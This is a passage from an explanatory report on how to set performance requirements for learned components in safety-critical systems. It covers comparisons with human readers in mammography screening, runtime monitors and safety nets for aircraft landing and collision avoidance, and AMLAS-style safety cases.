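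d + 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. Suppose doctors miss 10 percent of fractures and a hospital sets a margin of 3 percentage points for a model. The results below are invented.

| Fractures in each group | Doctors miss | Model misses | Interval for the difference, in points | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10.0% | 10.5% | −5.4 to 6.4 | Not shown |
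| 2,000 | 10.0% | 10.5% | −1.4 to 2.4 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 10.0% | 12.0% | 1.1 to 2.9 | Yes |

With 200 fractures, the difference is not statistically significant, but the model still fails because the data are compatible with it being 6 points worse. With 10,000 fractures, the model passes although it is almost certainly worse than the doctors. Accepting it makes sense only if the hospital gets something in return, such as faster results. The comparative approach therefore still requires a decision about how much harm is tolerable, but the decision is about the additional harm rather than the total.

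Researchers set the margin, the largest drop in performance they will accept, in different ways. *Lessons learned from independent external validation of an AI tool*, a study of breast screening, uses a margin of 5 percentage points, so specificity (the share of healthy women whom the reader correctly clears) could fall from 92 to 87 percent. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* uses a relative margin of 10 percent, so specificity could fall from 92 to about 83 percent.

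Such margins can be looser than they seem. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, compared a Google model working alone with the first of the two people who normally read each mammogram in Britain. They used scans of 115,973 women and a margin of 5 percentage points, which they describe as stringent by the standards of earlier research. The human readers wrongly flagged 4.8 percent of healthy women, so the margin would have allowed the model to flag up to 9.8 percent, about twice as many. The model flagged 5.7 percent. It also found 54.1 percent of the cancers, against 43.7 percent for the readers. Both figures are low because the researchers counted every cancer found within 39 months.

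### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest comparative evidence comes from a randomised trial reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, The Lancet, January 2026). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers assigned 105,934 Swedish women to one of two kinds of screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI program determined whether one or two radiologists should read it, and helped them spot suspicious areas.

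The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Some of these are tumours that the readers missed. The control group had 176 interval cancers per 100,000 women, so the researchers' relative margin of 20 percent would have allowed about 35 more per 100,000.

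The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000, a ratio of 0.88. The confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, just inside the limit of 1.20. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, told Science Media Centre Spain that the 12 percent reduction was clinically relevant (*A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves*, 2026). A reduction of that size would be relevant if real, but the interval also allows for an 18 percent increase. The trial shows that AI support did not make interval cancers much more common, but it doesn't settle whether AI made them rarer.

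Screening found 80.5 percent of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8 percent in the control group, a statistically significant difference. Specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups. The higher share could come from detecting more cancers at screening or from having fewer interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, gives the detection rates as 6.4 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the control group. If interval cancers had been equally common in both groups, the extra detections would have raised the share from 73.8 to about 78 percent. Some of those extra cancers might never have caused harm, and Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

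At least one radiologist read every mammogram in both groups. The result therefore applies to radiologists working with this program and does not show what the program could do alone. Miranda Gómez adds that the researchers tested one program and one type of mammography machine, in one country.

Comparing a model only with a human reader can suggest a benefit that disappears once staff act on the model's output, as Warren and colleagues found. They used the Google model from the British study in place of the second reader for 45,602 women. Pairs of human readers then settled the cases that each clinic would normally send to arbitration. Before arbitration, the first reader and the model had together flagged 65.4 percent of the cancers, against 55.7 percent for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures were 49.2 and 48.0 percent, and the interval for the difference included zero. The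 arbitrators had overruled the model on 93 women who did have cancer. They had some reason to, because in 36 of the 84 cases where experts had recorded the tumour's location, the model had marked the wrong place.

### A requirement taken from human eyesight

A comparison with people can also set a requirement for a component before anyone has built the system around it. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) propose that a change to an image should not affect the component's decisions if it does not affect people's.

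The researchers first needed a measure of how much an image has changed. The strength of an alteration is a poor measure because the same brightening can make a dark photograph easier to see and a pale one harder to see. They used Visual Information Fidelity, a formula that estimates how much of the original's visual information survives, and defined visual change as 1 minus the result. A visual change of 0 means people would notice no difference or find the image improved, and 1 means no useful information remains.

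About 2,000 online participants then looked at photographs for a fifth of a second each and said whether each one contained a car. The photographs included 1,000 images for each of eight kinds of alteration, such as blur, noise and artificial frost, and each image received five answers. The researchers sorted the answers by visual change and looked for the level at which accuracy fell significantly below accuracy on the originals, which was 0.84 for frost. The resulting requirement is that the component be at least as accurate on frosted images with a visual change of up to 0.84 as it is on clear ones.

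None of the 13 image models tested met the requirements with 95 percent confidence. This rule is in effect a non-inferiority test with a margin of zero, so a model whose accuracy did not change at all would fail it about 95 times in 100. ResNet50, a standard model, lost only half a percentage point under frost, from 99.57 to 99.07 percent.

The method can also change how models rank. Existing benchmarks apply five preset strengths of each alteration and often include too many mild ones, whereas Hu and colleagues sampled the whole range that people tolerate. When they tested seven models on small images with frost, the benchmark's third-placed model moved up to first, the second fell to fourth and the last rose to fifth. The ranking of six models tested on larger photographs with frost stayed the same.

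The new ranking measures lost accuracy, so a higher place does not always mean a better component. In frost, the model now ranked first fell from 99.55 to 97.65 percent and the second from 99.69 to 97.71, so the second was still slightly more accurate. Likewise, a component that recognises 60 percent of cars in clear photographs would meet the requirement if it still recognised 60 percent in frost. There must also be a separate requirement for basic accuracy.

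### A 5 percent limit on disagreement

For some jobs, nobody can say which answers are right. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a government pilot in scoring bids for contracts. Two officials normally score each bid, but the pilot replaced one of them with the language model GPT-4o, which received the bid and the scoring rules. Since bids have no true score, Lee, Zhu and colleagues measured how often the two reviewers were inconsistent. Over 200 synthetic bids, the inconsistency rate was 3.0 percent for two humans and 2.8 percent for a human with the model. The researchers concluded that the new process was no worse than the old, and that 2.8 percent was safely below a "predefined acceptance threshold" of 5 percent.

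The paper does not explain who chose the 5 percent limit or why. Its definition applies the limit to the difference between the two rates, which was −0.2 points, but its test applies it to the 2.8 percent rate itself. A 5-point limit on the difference would let inconsistency rise from 3.0 to 8.0 percent, while a 5 percent ceiling on the rate would let it rise to 5.0 percent, two thirds more than today. A contracting authority might have good reasons for either, such as the cost of resolving a disputed score, but the safety case would have to state them.

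The evidence also doesn't fully support the conclusion. If the percentages are shares of the 200 bids, the gap is less than half a bid. If we treat the two sets of reviews as separate samples, the formula above gives an interval of about −3.5 to 3.1 points for the gap, so the data cannot rule out a doubling of inconsistency. Agreement also doesn't show that the choices are correct, because if the model and the official both favour well-written bids over good ones, they will agree on the wrong supplier.

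Lee and colleagues also offer a template for updated models, in which a developer argues that the new version shows "no statistically significant degradation" from the previous one. A small enough test will support that claim for almost any update. Even with a proper margin, losses can accumulate, since three updates that are each 2 points worse than the last leave the model 6 points worse overall. Developers can prevent this by comparing every version with the original human practice.

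### Which human, and which mistakes

Kelly and colleagues chose the first reader for their main comparison as the best representative of a typical reader. The argument for this choice is that total harm falls whenever the machine outperforms whoever would otherwise have done the work. If a clinic's readers miss 10 percent of tumours on average and its best reader misses 5 percent, a model that misses 8 percent improves on the average and is worse only for patients the best reader would have seen.

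The main argument for holding a model to a stricter standard than the average person is that it repeats its mistakes wherever it is installed, whereas one careless reader of medical images affects one clinic. The average also includes people who are tired or drunk, which is why British law compares automated vehicles with careful and competent drivers. Neither argument settles the matter for every use, because the right comparison also depends on who would otherwise do the job. If a clinic can choose between the model and its best reader, the best reader is the relevant comparison, but if the alternative is whoever is on duty, the relevant comparison is the average reader.

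Researchers then have to measure human performance, which is difficult. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) recruited 7,718 people to estimate average performance on 14 kinds of image alteration, and found that none of their models fully matched it across the whole range. But the participants were online volunteers who saw each picture for a fifth of a second, and a driver can look for longer. Tagiew and Balaji published 711 measurements from 43 qualified train drivers in simulators. The drivers knew they had to sound the horn at coloured cubes, which appeared every few kilometres on some routes. Real obstacles are much rarer, so drivers on real routes are probably less alert. The cleaned data also omit how many cubes the drivers missed, which is the number a regulator would most want.

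Two methods with equal error rates can also make different errors. In a simulation by Kelly and colleagues, a human reader working with the model found 231 cancers that two humans had missed, and missed 40 that the two humans had found. The result is clearly favourable overall, but the 40 women would be worse off. Defenders of the comparative approach can reply that any change of practice, including hiring a new radiologist, leaves some patients worse off. That is a fair answer if the errors are equally serious, but otherwise researchers need a separate margin for each kind of error, or weights like those in the skin cancer example.

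### Groups too small to test

An average can also hide harm to one group. If detection falls by 20 points for a group that makes up 5 percent of the cancer cases and stays the same for everyone else, overall detection falls by only 1 point, well within a 5-point margin.

The remedy is to test each group separately, but this needs far more data. Two groups in the study by Kelly and colleagues failed the 5-point margin. Among women from the most deprived tenth of areas, the share of cancers the model found was 7 points higher than the human reader's, but the interval ran from 10 points lower to 24 points higher. Among women of mixed ethnicity, the model's share was about 5 points lower, based on only 21 cancers. These results don't establish whether the model is unfair to these women or safe for them. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a conclusive test needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers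 per group, or about 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. The Swedish researchers collected no data on ethnicity, so nobody can check their trial this way.

A comparison can also go out of date. Kelly and colleagues ran the model silently at 12 London sites across two screening services, using thresholds based on older scans. It flagged 11.3 percent of women at one service and 12.3 percent at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8 and 5.3 percent. The team had aimed to keep the model's rate within 2 percentage points of the readers' rate. After they reset the thresholds, the model met that target at the first service but still flagged 10 percent at the second, where the readers flagged 4.7 percent.

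### Jobs that nobody does, or that too few people do

Some components do work that nobody did before, so there is no current error rate to match. In that case, European rail law requires the applicant to use codes of practice or an explicit risk estimate instead. Another option is to compare the component with having no service at all. For the skin cancer app, this would mean a comparison with people deciding for themselves whether to see a doctor. Researchers would have to find out how many people go to a clinic because of the app and how many stay at home because of it.

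The same reasoning can justify a component that is worse than an expert. Sánchez describes a trial in which an autonomous program screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease. It detected 87.2 percent of the cases and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of the people without the disease. Both rates met targets that the researchers had agreed in advance with the US Food and Drug Administration, and the researchers did not have to show that the program equalled a specialist. Suppose, with invented figures, that specialists detect 95 percent of cases among the patients they see, but only half of patients get an appointment. The specialists would then find 47.5 percent of all cases. If a program with the trial's detection rate reached 80 percent of patients, it would find about 70 percent.

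This holds only if the program reaches people who would otherwise go unexamined. If a clinic used it to replace specialist appointments that patients already attend, detection among those patients would fall from 95 to 87 percent. A program that only sets the order in which a specialist sees patients can be even less accurate, as long as the specialist eventually sees everyone. If the clinic instead sends home the patients the program clears, each missed case goes untreated until symptoms appear or the next screening finds it.

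## Finding requirements by designing whole systems around the component

An eye-screening program doesn't need to be as accurate if a specialist later sees every patient, because the specialist is a safeguard. Choosing a system's safeguards therefore determines how good its learned component has to be. In a paragraph on future research, Corso and colleagues suggest using this dependence to find requirements. They propose real-world challenge problems in which a machine learning model is crucial but is only one part of the system. Teams could design any system they liked around the model, and target requirements for the components might emerge from their designs. The researchers hope that such requirements would drive research and inform regulation.

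### How a challenge problem differs from a benchmark

A runway detection benchmark measures how many runways each team's model finds in the same set of pictures. A challenge problem on the same subject would require the teams to land an aircraft. One team might add a second camera, another might check the camera against satellite navigation, and another might return control to the pilot whenever the picture is unclear. The organisers would score the landings, so a team with a mediocre detector could win.

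According to *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on a US National Science Foundation workshop, the participants also called for shared competitions or benchmarks with a variety of safety problems and metrics, because safety depends so much on context. This idea is looser than the Stanford proposal, whose main product is a set of requirements.

### A procedure in six steps

The proposal is only a sketch. The steps below are a reconstruction of how it might work, with landing as the example.

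1. Choose the task and the operational domain, such as landing an airliner by camera, in clear daylight, on runways with standard markings.
2. Fix the tolerable harm, such as one landing in 100,000 in which the system guides the aircraft to the wrong place without warning.
3. Let teams build whatever systems they like.
4. Score each whole system on harmful landings and also on abandoned ones, since a system that never landed would otherwise win.
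5. Make the component gradually worse until the system exceeds the tolerable harm. The last acceptable level is the component's requirement in that design.
6. Compare these levels across the designs.

Without step 5, this would be an ordinary engineering competition. A winning entry shows that its component was good enough, but not how much worse the component could have been and still sufficed. Teams that want to win have no reason to find this out, so the rules would have to require it.

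Developers can study how component errors affect a whole system without training dozens of bad models. *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (2022) describes perception error models, which feed realistic mistakes into a simulated car without simulating light and sensors in detail.

*Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2023) gives the closest worked example of step 5. The method needs a simulator of the complete system, a tolerable probability of failure, and a list of characteristics to vary, which for a camera that looks out for other aircraft might be its detection probability and field of view. It finds the combinations of values for which the complete system's chance of failure very probably stays within the tolerable level.

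Their running example is a pendulum that a controller balances upright, using a perception model's estimates of its angle and speed. The system fails if the pendulum tilts 45 degrees or more. The researchers added random errors to both estimates and tried 21 values for the typical size of each error, giving 441 combinations. With 10,000 simulated runs per combination, they needed 4.41 million runs to find the combinations with a failure probability below 10 percent. They found most of these with only 5,000 runs by using a statistical model that assumes similar combinations have similar failure probabilities.

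The result is a region rather than a single threshold. A designer can pick any point in it, such as one with a less accurate angle estimate and a more accurate speed estimate, if the region includes one. The region is valid only for the simulated controller and for errors like the simulated ones.

### What a monitor does to the threshold

Suppose the organisers allow one harmful landing in 100,000. In a design without safeguards, where every error causes harm, the component can err in at most one landing in 100,000.

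Another team adds a *runtime monitor*, which checks the component during use and triggers a safe response when something seems wrong. Here the response is a go-around, in which the aircraft breaks off the approach, climbs and tries again. If the monitor catches 99 percent of the errors, the component can be allowed to err in almost one landing out of 1,000, nearly a hundred times as often as without the monitor.

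It is "almost" because go-arounds carry some risk too, and false alarms cause more of them. The design stays within its budget B if

e(1 − c) + [ec + (1 − e)f] × r ≤ B

where e is the share of landings in which the component errs, c is the share of those errors that the monitor catches, f is the share of other landings in which it raises a false alarm, and r is the probability that a go-around ends in harm. The square brackets contain the share of landings that end in a go-around. The table assumes that c is 99 percent and uses an invented r of one in 10,000.

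| False alarm rate | Go-arounds per 10,000 landings | Highest error rate allowed for the component |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 1 in 1,010 |
| 1% | 109 | 1 in 1,120 |
| 5% | 505 | 1 in 2,020 |
| 10% | 1,000 | none |

At a false alarm rate of 10 percent, false alarms use up the whole budget, so even a perfect component would only just meet it. An airline would probably have switched the monitor off long before the rate got that high, because one approach in ten would end in a go-around.

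The catch rate is also an average, so a high rate can hide conditions in which the monitor misses most errors. Suppose that one in ten of the component's errors happens when a low sun dazzles the camera, and that the monitor uses the same camera and misses all of these. If it catches 99 percent of the rest, 10.9 percent of all errors get through instead of 1 percent. Leaving go-around risk aside, the component must then err no more than once in 10,900 landings. If the monitor missed every error, the requirement would return to one in 100,000, and the monitor would only add false alarms.

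### Landing by camera

Vision-based landing is a good candidate for a real challenge problem because several groups already work on the same task with the same open data. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that estimates an aircraft's position from a camera in its nose. The system is intended for future airliners with one pilot, who may not be able to do everything a landing requires.

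The system first uses a learned model to draw a box around the runway. A second stage finds the runway's four corners inside the box, and conventional software then calculates the aircraft's position from the corners. The operational domain includes a cone-shaped region in front of the runway, extending out to 3 nautical miles and 4 degrees to either side.

The design work has already changed the task. An object detector cannot easily determine which of two parallel runways the aircraft should land on, so Cappi and colleagues limited the domain to approaches with only one candidate runway. They add that the system's designers would have to negotiate this restriction, which might mean changing the architecture. They leave deriving requirements for each stage out of scope, and call it "non trivial".

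Their data come from LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), an open collection of synthetic and real images. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) expands the dataset to about 110,000 synthetic images of runways at 260 major airports. The images come from five sources, including two flight simulators. Many show several runways, since airports with two or more handle 80 percent of commercial air traffic. *LARD 2.0* is a benchmark that tests only the stage that draws boxes.

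One of its results shows why a benchmark cannot set the requirement. The researchers trained one detector on runways viewed from an aircraft inside their approach cones, and another on these plus runways viewed from slightly outside their cones. They scored both by mean average precision, which falls when a detector misses runways, reports false ones or places boxes badly.

| Runways that count as correct | Trained inside the cone only | Trained on both |
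|---|---|---|
| Inside the cone | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Inside or slightly outside | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Which detector is better depends on what the aircraft does when the model finds a runway slightly outside the cone. A display that helps the pilot look around might benefit from the extra detections, while an automatic landing system might line up with the wrong runway. Bougacha and colleagues also offer a score that gives credit for these extra detections without penalizing missed ones. On it, the two detectors get 0.69 and 0.70. This makes the score more stable, but the landing system's designer still has to decide which detections are useful.

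### Checking the corners against the runway's shape

Researchers from Stanford and Airbus built a safeguard for the stage that finds the corners. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025), the model estimates each corner's position and how far off that estimate is likely to be. Software finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the four estimated corners. It then calculates where the real corners, whose coordinates are known, would appear in the picture if the aircraft were in that position and orientation.

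If the model is right, the predicted and recalculated corners nearly coincide. The monitor measures each gap relative to the model's uncertainty estimate, adds up the squares, and raises an alarm if the total is improbably large. Satellite navigation receivers use a similar check to detect a faulty satellite. Four corners provide eight coordinates, and the aircraft's position and orientation have six unknowns, which leaves only two spare measurements for detecting a contradiction.

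On LARD images, the average error was between 0.5 and 0.8 pixels, depending on the network. A common fault was placing the far end of the runway too close, by 184 metres in one example. When the researchers introduced this fault into all their validation images, the monitor's totals were clearly separate from the normal ones. The stated uncertainties were slightly too small, and the researchers suggest enlarging them by about 20 percent for safety-critical use.

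The monitor can detect only faults that make the corners inconsistent with the runway's real shape. Valentin and colleagues point out that if the errors in all the corners are perfectly correlated, the corners can fit a wrong position exactly. For instance, if a model marked the corners of an identical parallel runway, they would match a possible view of the intended runway from further to one side, and the check would pass.

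The study goes beyond a benchmark by adding a safeguard to the component, but it doesn't cover a whole landing system. It doesn't simulate landings or set a limit on how far off the calculated position may be. It also uses only one kind of artificial fault, so it can't give an overall catch rate. Because of these gaps, the study yields no requirement for the corner model.

### What three monitors catch and what they cost

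Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured both catches and false alarms for the stage that draws boxes. They tested three monitors:

- A domain monitor checks from the aircraft's position and orientation that it is inside the approach cone.
- An image monitor rejects pictures whose brightness, saturation, amount of detail or number of edges is extreme compared with the training images.
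- A model monitor checks whether the detector's internal values lie within the ranges they had when it was right.

The detector was wrong on 20.2 percent of 2,212 synthetic images with one runway each. The test was strict, requiring the predicted and true boxes to share at least 70 percent of their combined area. In the table below, the two middle columns give the researchers' results as shares of all images, and the last column is calculated from them.

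| Monitor | Wrong and accepted | Right but rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Domain | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors catch about half of the errors. But they also reject 39 percent of the images that the detector got right, so its results on the images they accept are hardly more reliable than before. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have left an error rate of 20.2 percent, and the monitors reduce it only to 17.7 percent. The 39 percent includes some rejections that the domain monitor is supposed to make, because it should reject any image taken outside the cone, even if the detector is right. Still, Dario and colleagues conclude that the system would be available too rarely for safety-critical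 use.

These rates are far from those in the landing calculation. If they applied to whole landings, the component could err only once in about 52,000 landings, even without counting false alarms. With the invented go-around risk of one in 10,000, the false alarms alone would use nearly four times the budget. A real system would examine many images per landing, and combining them might improve both rates, but the study treats each image separately.

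The researchers also tested images with added noise, fog, blur or brightness. In the heaviest noise, the detector was wrong four times out of five, and the model monitor caught only 6 percent of its errors, compared with 20 percent on ordinary images. The model monitor depends on the detector's internal values, so noise that disturbs the detector also disturbs the monitor, and the two fail together. The image monitor caught every error in heavy noise, but only by rejecting every image. With one type of blur at medium strength, it caught only 16 percent of the errors.

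Monitors make such mistakes because nobody on board knows the right answer while the system is running, a limitation that *Science of Safe AI* also notes. Monitors therefore have to look for signs of an error, such as an unusual image or an impossible runway estimate.

### A safety net and the accuracy it allows

For some tasks, developers do know the right answer to every input in advance. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), from the German Aerospace Center, studies systems that advise pilots how to avoid a collision. Engineers have calculated the best advice for a very large number of situations, but the resulting table takes up at least 4 gigabytes, and a current flight computer cited in the paper has only 512 megabytes of memory.

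A neural network can reproduce the table in far less space, though it gets some entries wrong. The developers run the network on every entry and store the ones it gets wrong, with the correct advice, in a small additional table called a *safety net*. In flight, the software checks the safety net first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there.

The combined system gives the right advice for every entry, however bad the network is. The network's accuracy therefore affects only how much memory the system needs. In a simplified system for climbing and descending, the network was right on 97.77 percent of entries, and the combined system used 223 megabytes, nearly all of it for the safety net. In a much smaller system for turning left or right, the network was right on 99.65 percent of entries, and the combined system used under 5 megabytes.

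Christensen and colleagues do not set a minimum accuracy, but their figures are enough to calculate one. The climbing and descending system has about 36.5 million entries, and each stored mistake takes up about 280 bytes. If the software could use all 512 megabytes, it could store 1.8 million mistakes, or 5 percent of the entries, so the network would have to be right on about 95 percent of them.

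The researchers also describe a more compact format that needs 17 bytes per mistake. The same memory could then hold 30 million mistakes, so the network would need to be right on only 18 percent of entries instead of 95 percent, and the advice would be just as safe.

The guarantee covers only the situations in the table. Real distances and speeds fall between the entries, so the software uses the closest one, and the method does not prove that the resulting advice is right for the actual situation. A complete collision avoidance system would also have many more entries than these simplified versions. The approach cannot be used for landing, because nobody can list every picture a camera might take of a runway.

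### One perception system, three ways of steering

Another kind of safeguard corrects the component's output instead of rejecting it. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) tests this on a simulated car that follows another car along a lane. Learned models estimate the distance to the car ahead and the car's position in the lane. The tests cover 54 scenarios, which combine three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering methods.

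Given perfect information, the car was safe in all 54 scenarios, but when it used the learned models it was safe only in the nine with clear skies. In the other 45, it left its lane or hit the car ahead.

To correct the estimates, the team collected 5,000 examples of the models' estimates paired with the true values. They used these to train a second network that takes an estimate and returns a range of possible true situations. The controller then acts on the most dangerous situation in the range. For example, if the models estimate a gap of 30 metres and the range runs from 22 to 35, the car behaves as if the gap were 22 metres. The team proved that the car stays safe if the true situation always lies within the range and a few other assumptions hold.

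The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe, and journeys took 2.8 percent longer on average. Miao and colleagues attribute the remaining 12 to cases where the true value fell outside the range. On test data, the range contained the true value 91.2 percent of the time.

The results also depended heavily on the steering method. Each method had 15 unsafe scenarios, and the correction made 6 of them safe with one method, 12 with another and all 15 with the last. The roads, weather, learned models and correction were the same. A perception system that was good enough for one steering method was therefore not good enough for the others. The paper gives one outcome per scenario, so chance may have influenced the exact counts.

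The correction builds on a *perception contract*, which is close to a component requirement. It limits how wrong an estimate may be in each situation, so that the car stays safe if the component stays within the limits. In this study, however, the team learned the range of errors from the component's behaviour. That range describes how wrong the models are, which may be more than the car can tolerate.

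### What DARPA's challenge problems produced

The US defence research agency DARPA has organised research around challenge problems on a larger scale. Its Assured Autonomy programme prioritised problems involving air, land and underwater vehicles, according to an announcement republished by the Lifeboat Foundation. It aimed to develop tools for use during design and operation to keep such vehicles acceptably safe.

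One task from this work was taxiing an aircraft by camera. A learned component estimates where the centreline is, and a controller steers. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) sets goals for the whole system of keeping the aircraft on the runway or taxiway and minimising unnecessary stops. A monitor that stopped the aircraft whenever the estimate was in doubt would not meet the second goal. The company's design uses several different monitors based on conventional algorithms that engineers can verify. The company also warns in its slides that a monitor and backup may be as hard to verify as the learned component, in which case they would add little assurance.

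Fremont and colleagues (2020) took a similar whole-system view of an experimental Boeing taxiing system. They automatically searched for conditions in which the simulated aircraft strayed far from the centreline, and used their tools to retrain the neural network. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) develops ways to measure how much confidence to place in a taxiing component.

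The taxiing work produced monitors, search tools and measures of confidence, but it does not seem to have produced a figure that other teams could adopt for how accurate a centreline estimate must be. Finding such a figure was not the programme's stated purpose, so its absence is weak evidence against the Stanford proposal. But it suggests that challenge problems will not produce requirements unless the organisers ask for them.

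### One design or a range of designs

The examples support the objection that a requirement found this way holds for only one design. Changing the file format lowered the minimum accuracy required of a collision avoidance network from 95 to 18 percent, and the choice of steering method determined whether a perception system was good enough. An organiser who published either number as the requirement for "collision avoidance" or "cruise control" would mislead any team with a different design.

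The natural reply is to publish results for a range of designs. For a budget of one harmful landing in 100,000, and leaving go-around risk aside, monitors of different quality give this trade-off:

| Errors the monitor catches | Component may err once in |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100,000 landings |
| 90% | 10,000 landings |
| 99% | 1,000 landings |
| 99.9% | 100 landings |

A team whose detector errs once in 5,000 landings can calculate that it needs a monitor that catches at least 95 percent of those errors. A funder can ask whether it would be cheaper to cut the error rate of detectors or the miss rate of monitors by a factor of ten. The two analyses of the aircraft braking system already provide two points on such a curve, since the looser confirmation rule permitted a higher miss rate but caused more false alarms.

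The reply works well when designs differ in one or two measurable ways. Real designs differ in many, including their sensors, software and crews, so ten entries would give ten separate points with no obvious way to draw a curve through them. Katz and colleagues offer a method for mapping the acceptable region around each point, but it requires a simulator for every design. A monitor's catch rate also varies with conditions, as the drop from 20 to 6 percent in heavy noise shows. Each point on the curve would therefore need a label giving the conditions and kinds of error for which it holds.

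A successful design shows that a certain level of accuracy is sufficient with certain safeguards, but no number of entries can show that the level is necessary, because somebody may later invent a better safeguard. A regulator or buyer could use the results as examples of acceptable combinations, but not as proof that a weaker component is unsafe.

The organisers still have to decide in step 2 how much harm is tolerable, and they could take the limit from aviation rules or from the record of human pilots. The challenge adds a way to compare different divisions of the same harm budget in systems that people have built.

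Much of the material for such a comparison already exists for vision-based landing: an operational domain, open data, detectors, and monitors with measured weaknesses. The landing studies still lack a limit on position errors at each stage of the approach and a simulator that connects the camera to a flying aircraft. With both, a team could worsen its corner model step by step and report the point at which landings become unsafe.

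## Judging by a reasoned argument and a disciplined process

A team that finds the point at which simulated landings become unsafe still has to convince an aviation authority that the simulator is realistic and that the aircraft carries the model the team tested. The measured error rate can't establish either. Many safety engineers therefore think that no score can settle whether a component is good enough. They think reviewers should treat the score as one piece of evidence, and should also judge the reasons for trusting it and the care that went into building the component.

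A dangerous output can even be scored as a success. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) mention a program that helps diagnose prostate cancer. Deployment revealed a hazard that nobody had identified at the design stage. The program could correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the tissue on the accompanying map, and an accuracy figure would count that case as correct.

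### One claim about a pedestrian detector

A safety case has a *claim* about the system, *evidence* such as test results, an *argument* for why the evidence supports the claim, and the *assumptions* behind that argument. For the car with automatic brakes, the top claim might be that it brakes in time for pedestrians who step out in town streets. Engineers divide this into claims about the brakes, the radar and the camera component. The claim about the camera component is that it misses no more than 2 percent of pedestrians closer than 40 metres.

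Suppose the component misses 150 of the 10,000 pedestrians in a test, or 1.5 percent. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 1.7 percent. The result supports the claim only if the test streets resemble the streets where people will drive the car, the developers did not use the test pictures to tune the model, and the labellers marked every pedestrian.

If the labellers overlooked 3 percent of the pedestrians, mostly dim figures at the roadside, and the component missed the same ones, nobody would count those misses as errors. The pictures would really contain 10,309 pedestrians, and the component would have missed 459 of them. Its true miss rate would be 4.5 percent, more than twice the limit. A larger test with the same labellers would still give 1.5 percent. In a safety case, the claim that the labels are complete needs its own evidence, such as a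 second team's check of a random sample.

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues built a full safety case for the learned component of a pedestrian braking system. They used AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York.

### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS gives developers a template argument for each of six stages, with blanks for the details of their own component. Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with a car that has to recognise stop signs.

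| Stage | What developers must establish | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | What the component must do for the system to be safe, and where | Detect the sign in 95 percent of frames within 80 metres |
| 2. Requirements | That the model's metrics express this need | Mean average precision of at least 0.90, including in rain, fog and glare |
| 3. Data | That the data are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete | Remove German signs that British roads don't have, and add synthetic pictures of heavy rain |
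| 4. Learning | That the type of model and the training suit the requirements | Record why the team chose this model and how it traded misses against false alarms |
| 5. Verification | That the model meets the requirements on data its developers have not used | Find the density of fog at which the score drops below 0.90 |
| 6. Deployment | That the model still works in the vehicle, and that somebody will notice if conditions change | Repeat the tests after compressing the model for the car's computer |

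Engineers first set a performance threshold at stage 1. They decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver. They then allow for the number of signs on the road and the number of camera frames in which each one appears. Paterson and colleagues name these steps but do not show the arithmetic that leads to 95 percent. At stage 2 the threshold becomes a mean average precision of 0.90, a single score that combines misses, false alarms and errors of position.

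The two thresholds don't match. A detector that finds the sign in 90 percent of frames and never raises a false alarm has an average precision of 0.90, so it meets the model's requirement. But it misses the sign in 10 percent of frames, and the safety requirement allows only 5 percent. Paterson and colleagues say developers must show that the 0.90 threshold satisfies all the safety requirements, and a reviewer who insisted on this would find the flaw. AMLAS requires developers to justify the threshold but gives no method for calculating it. Its creators list the choice of precise metrics as an open question.

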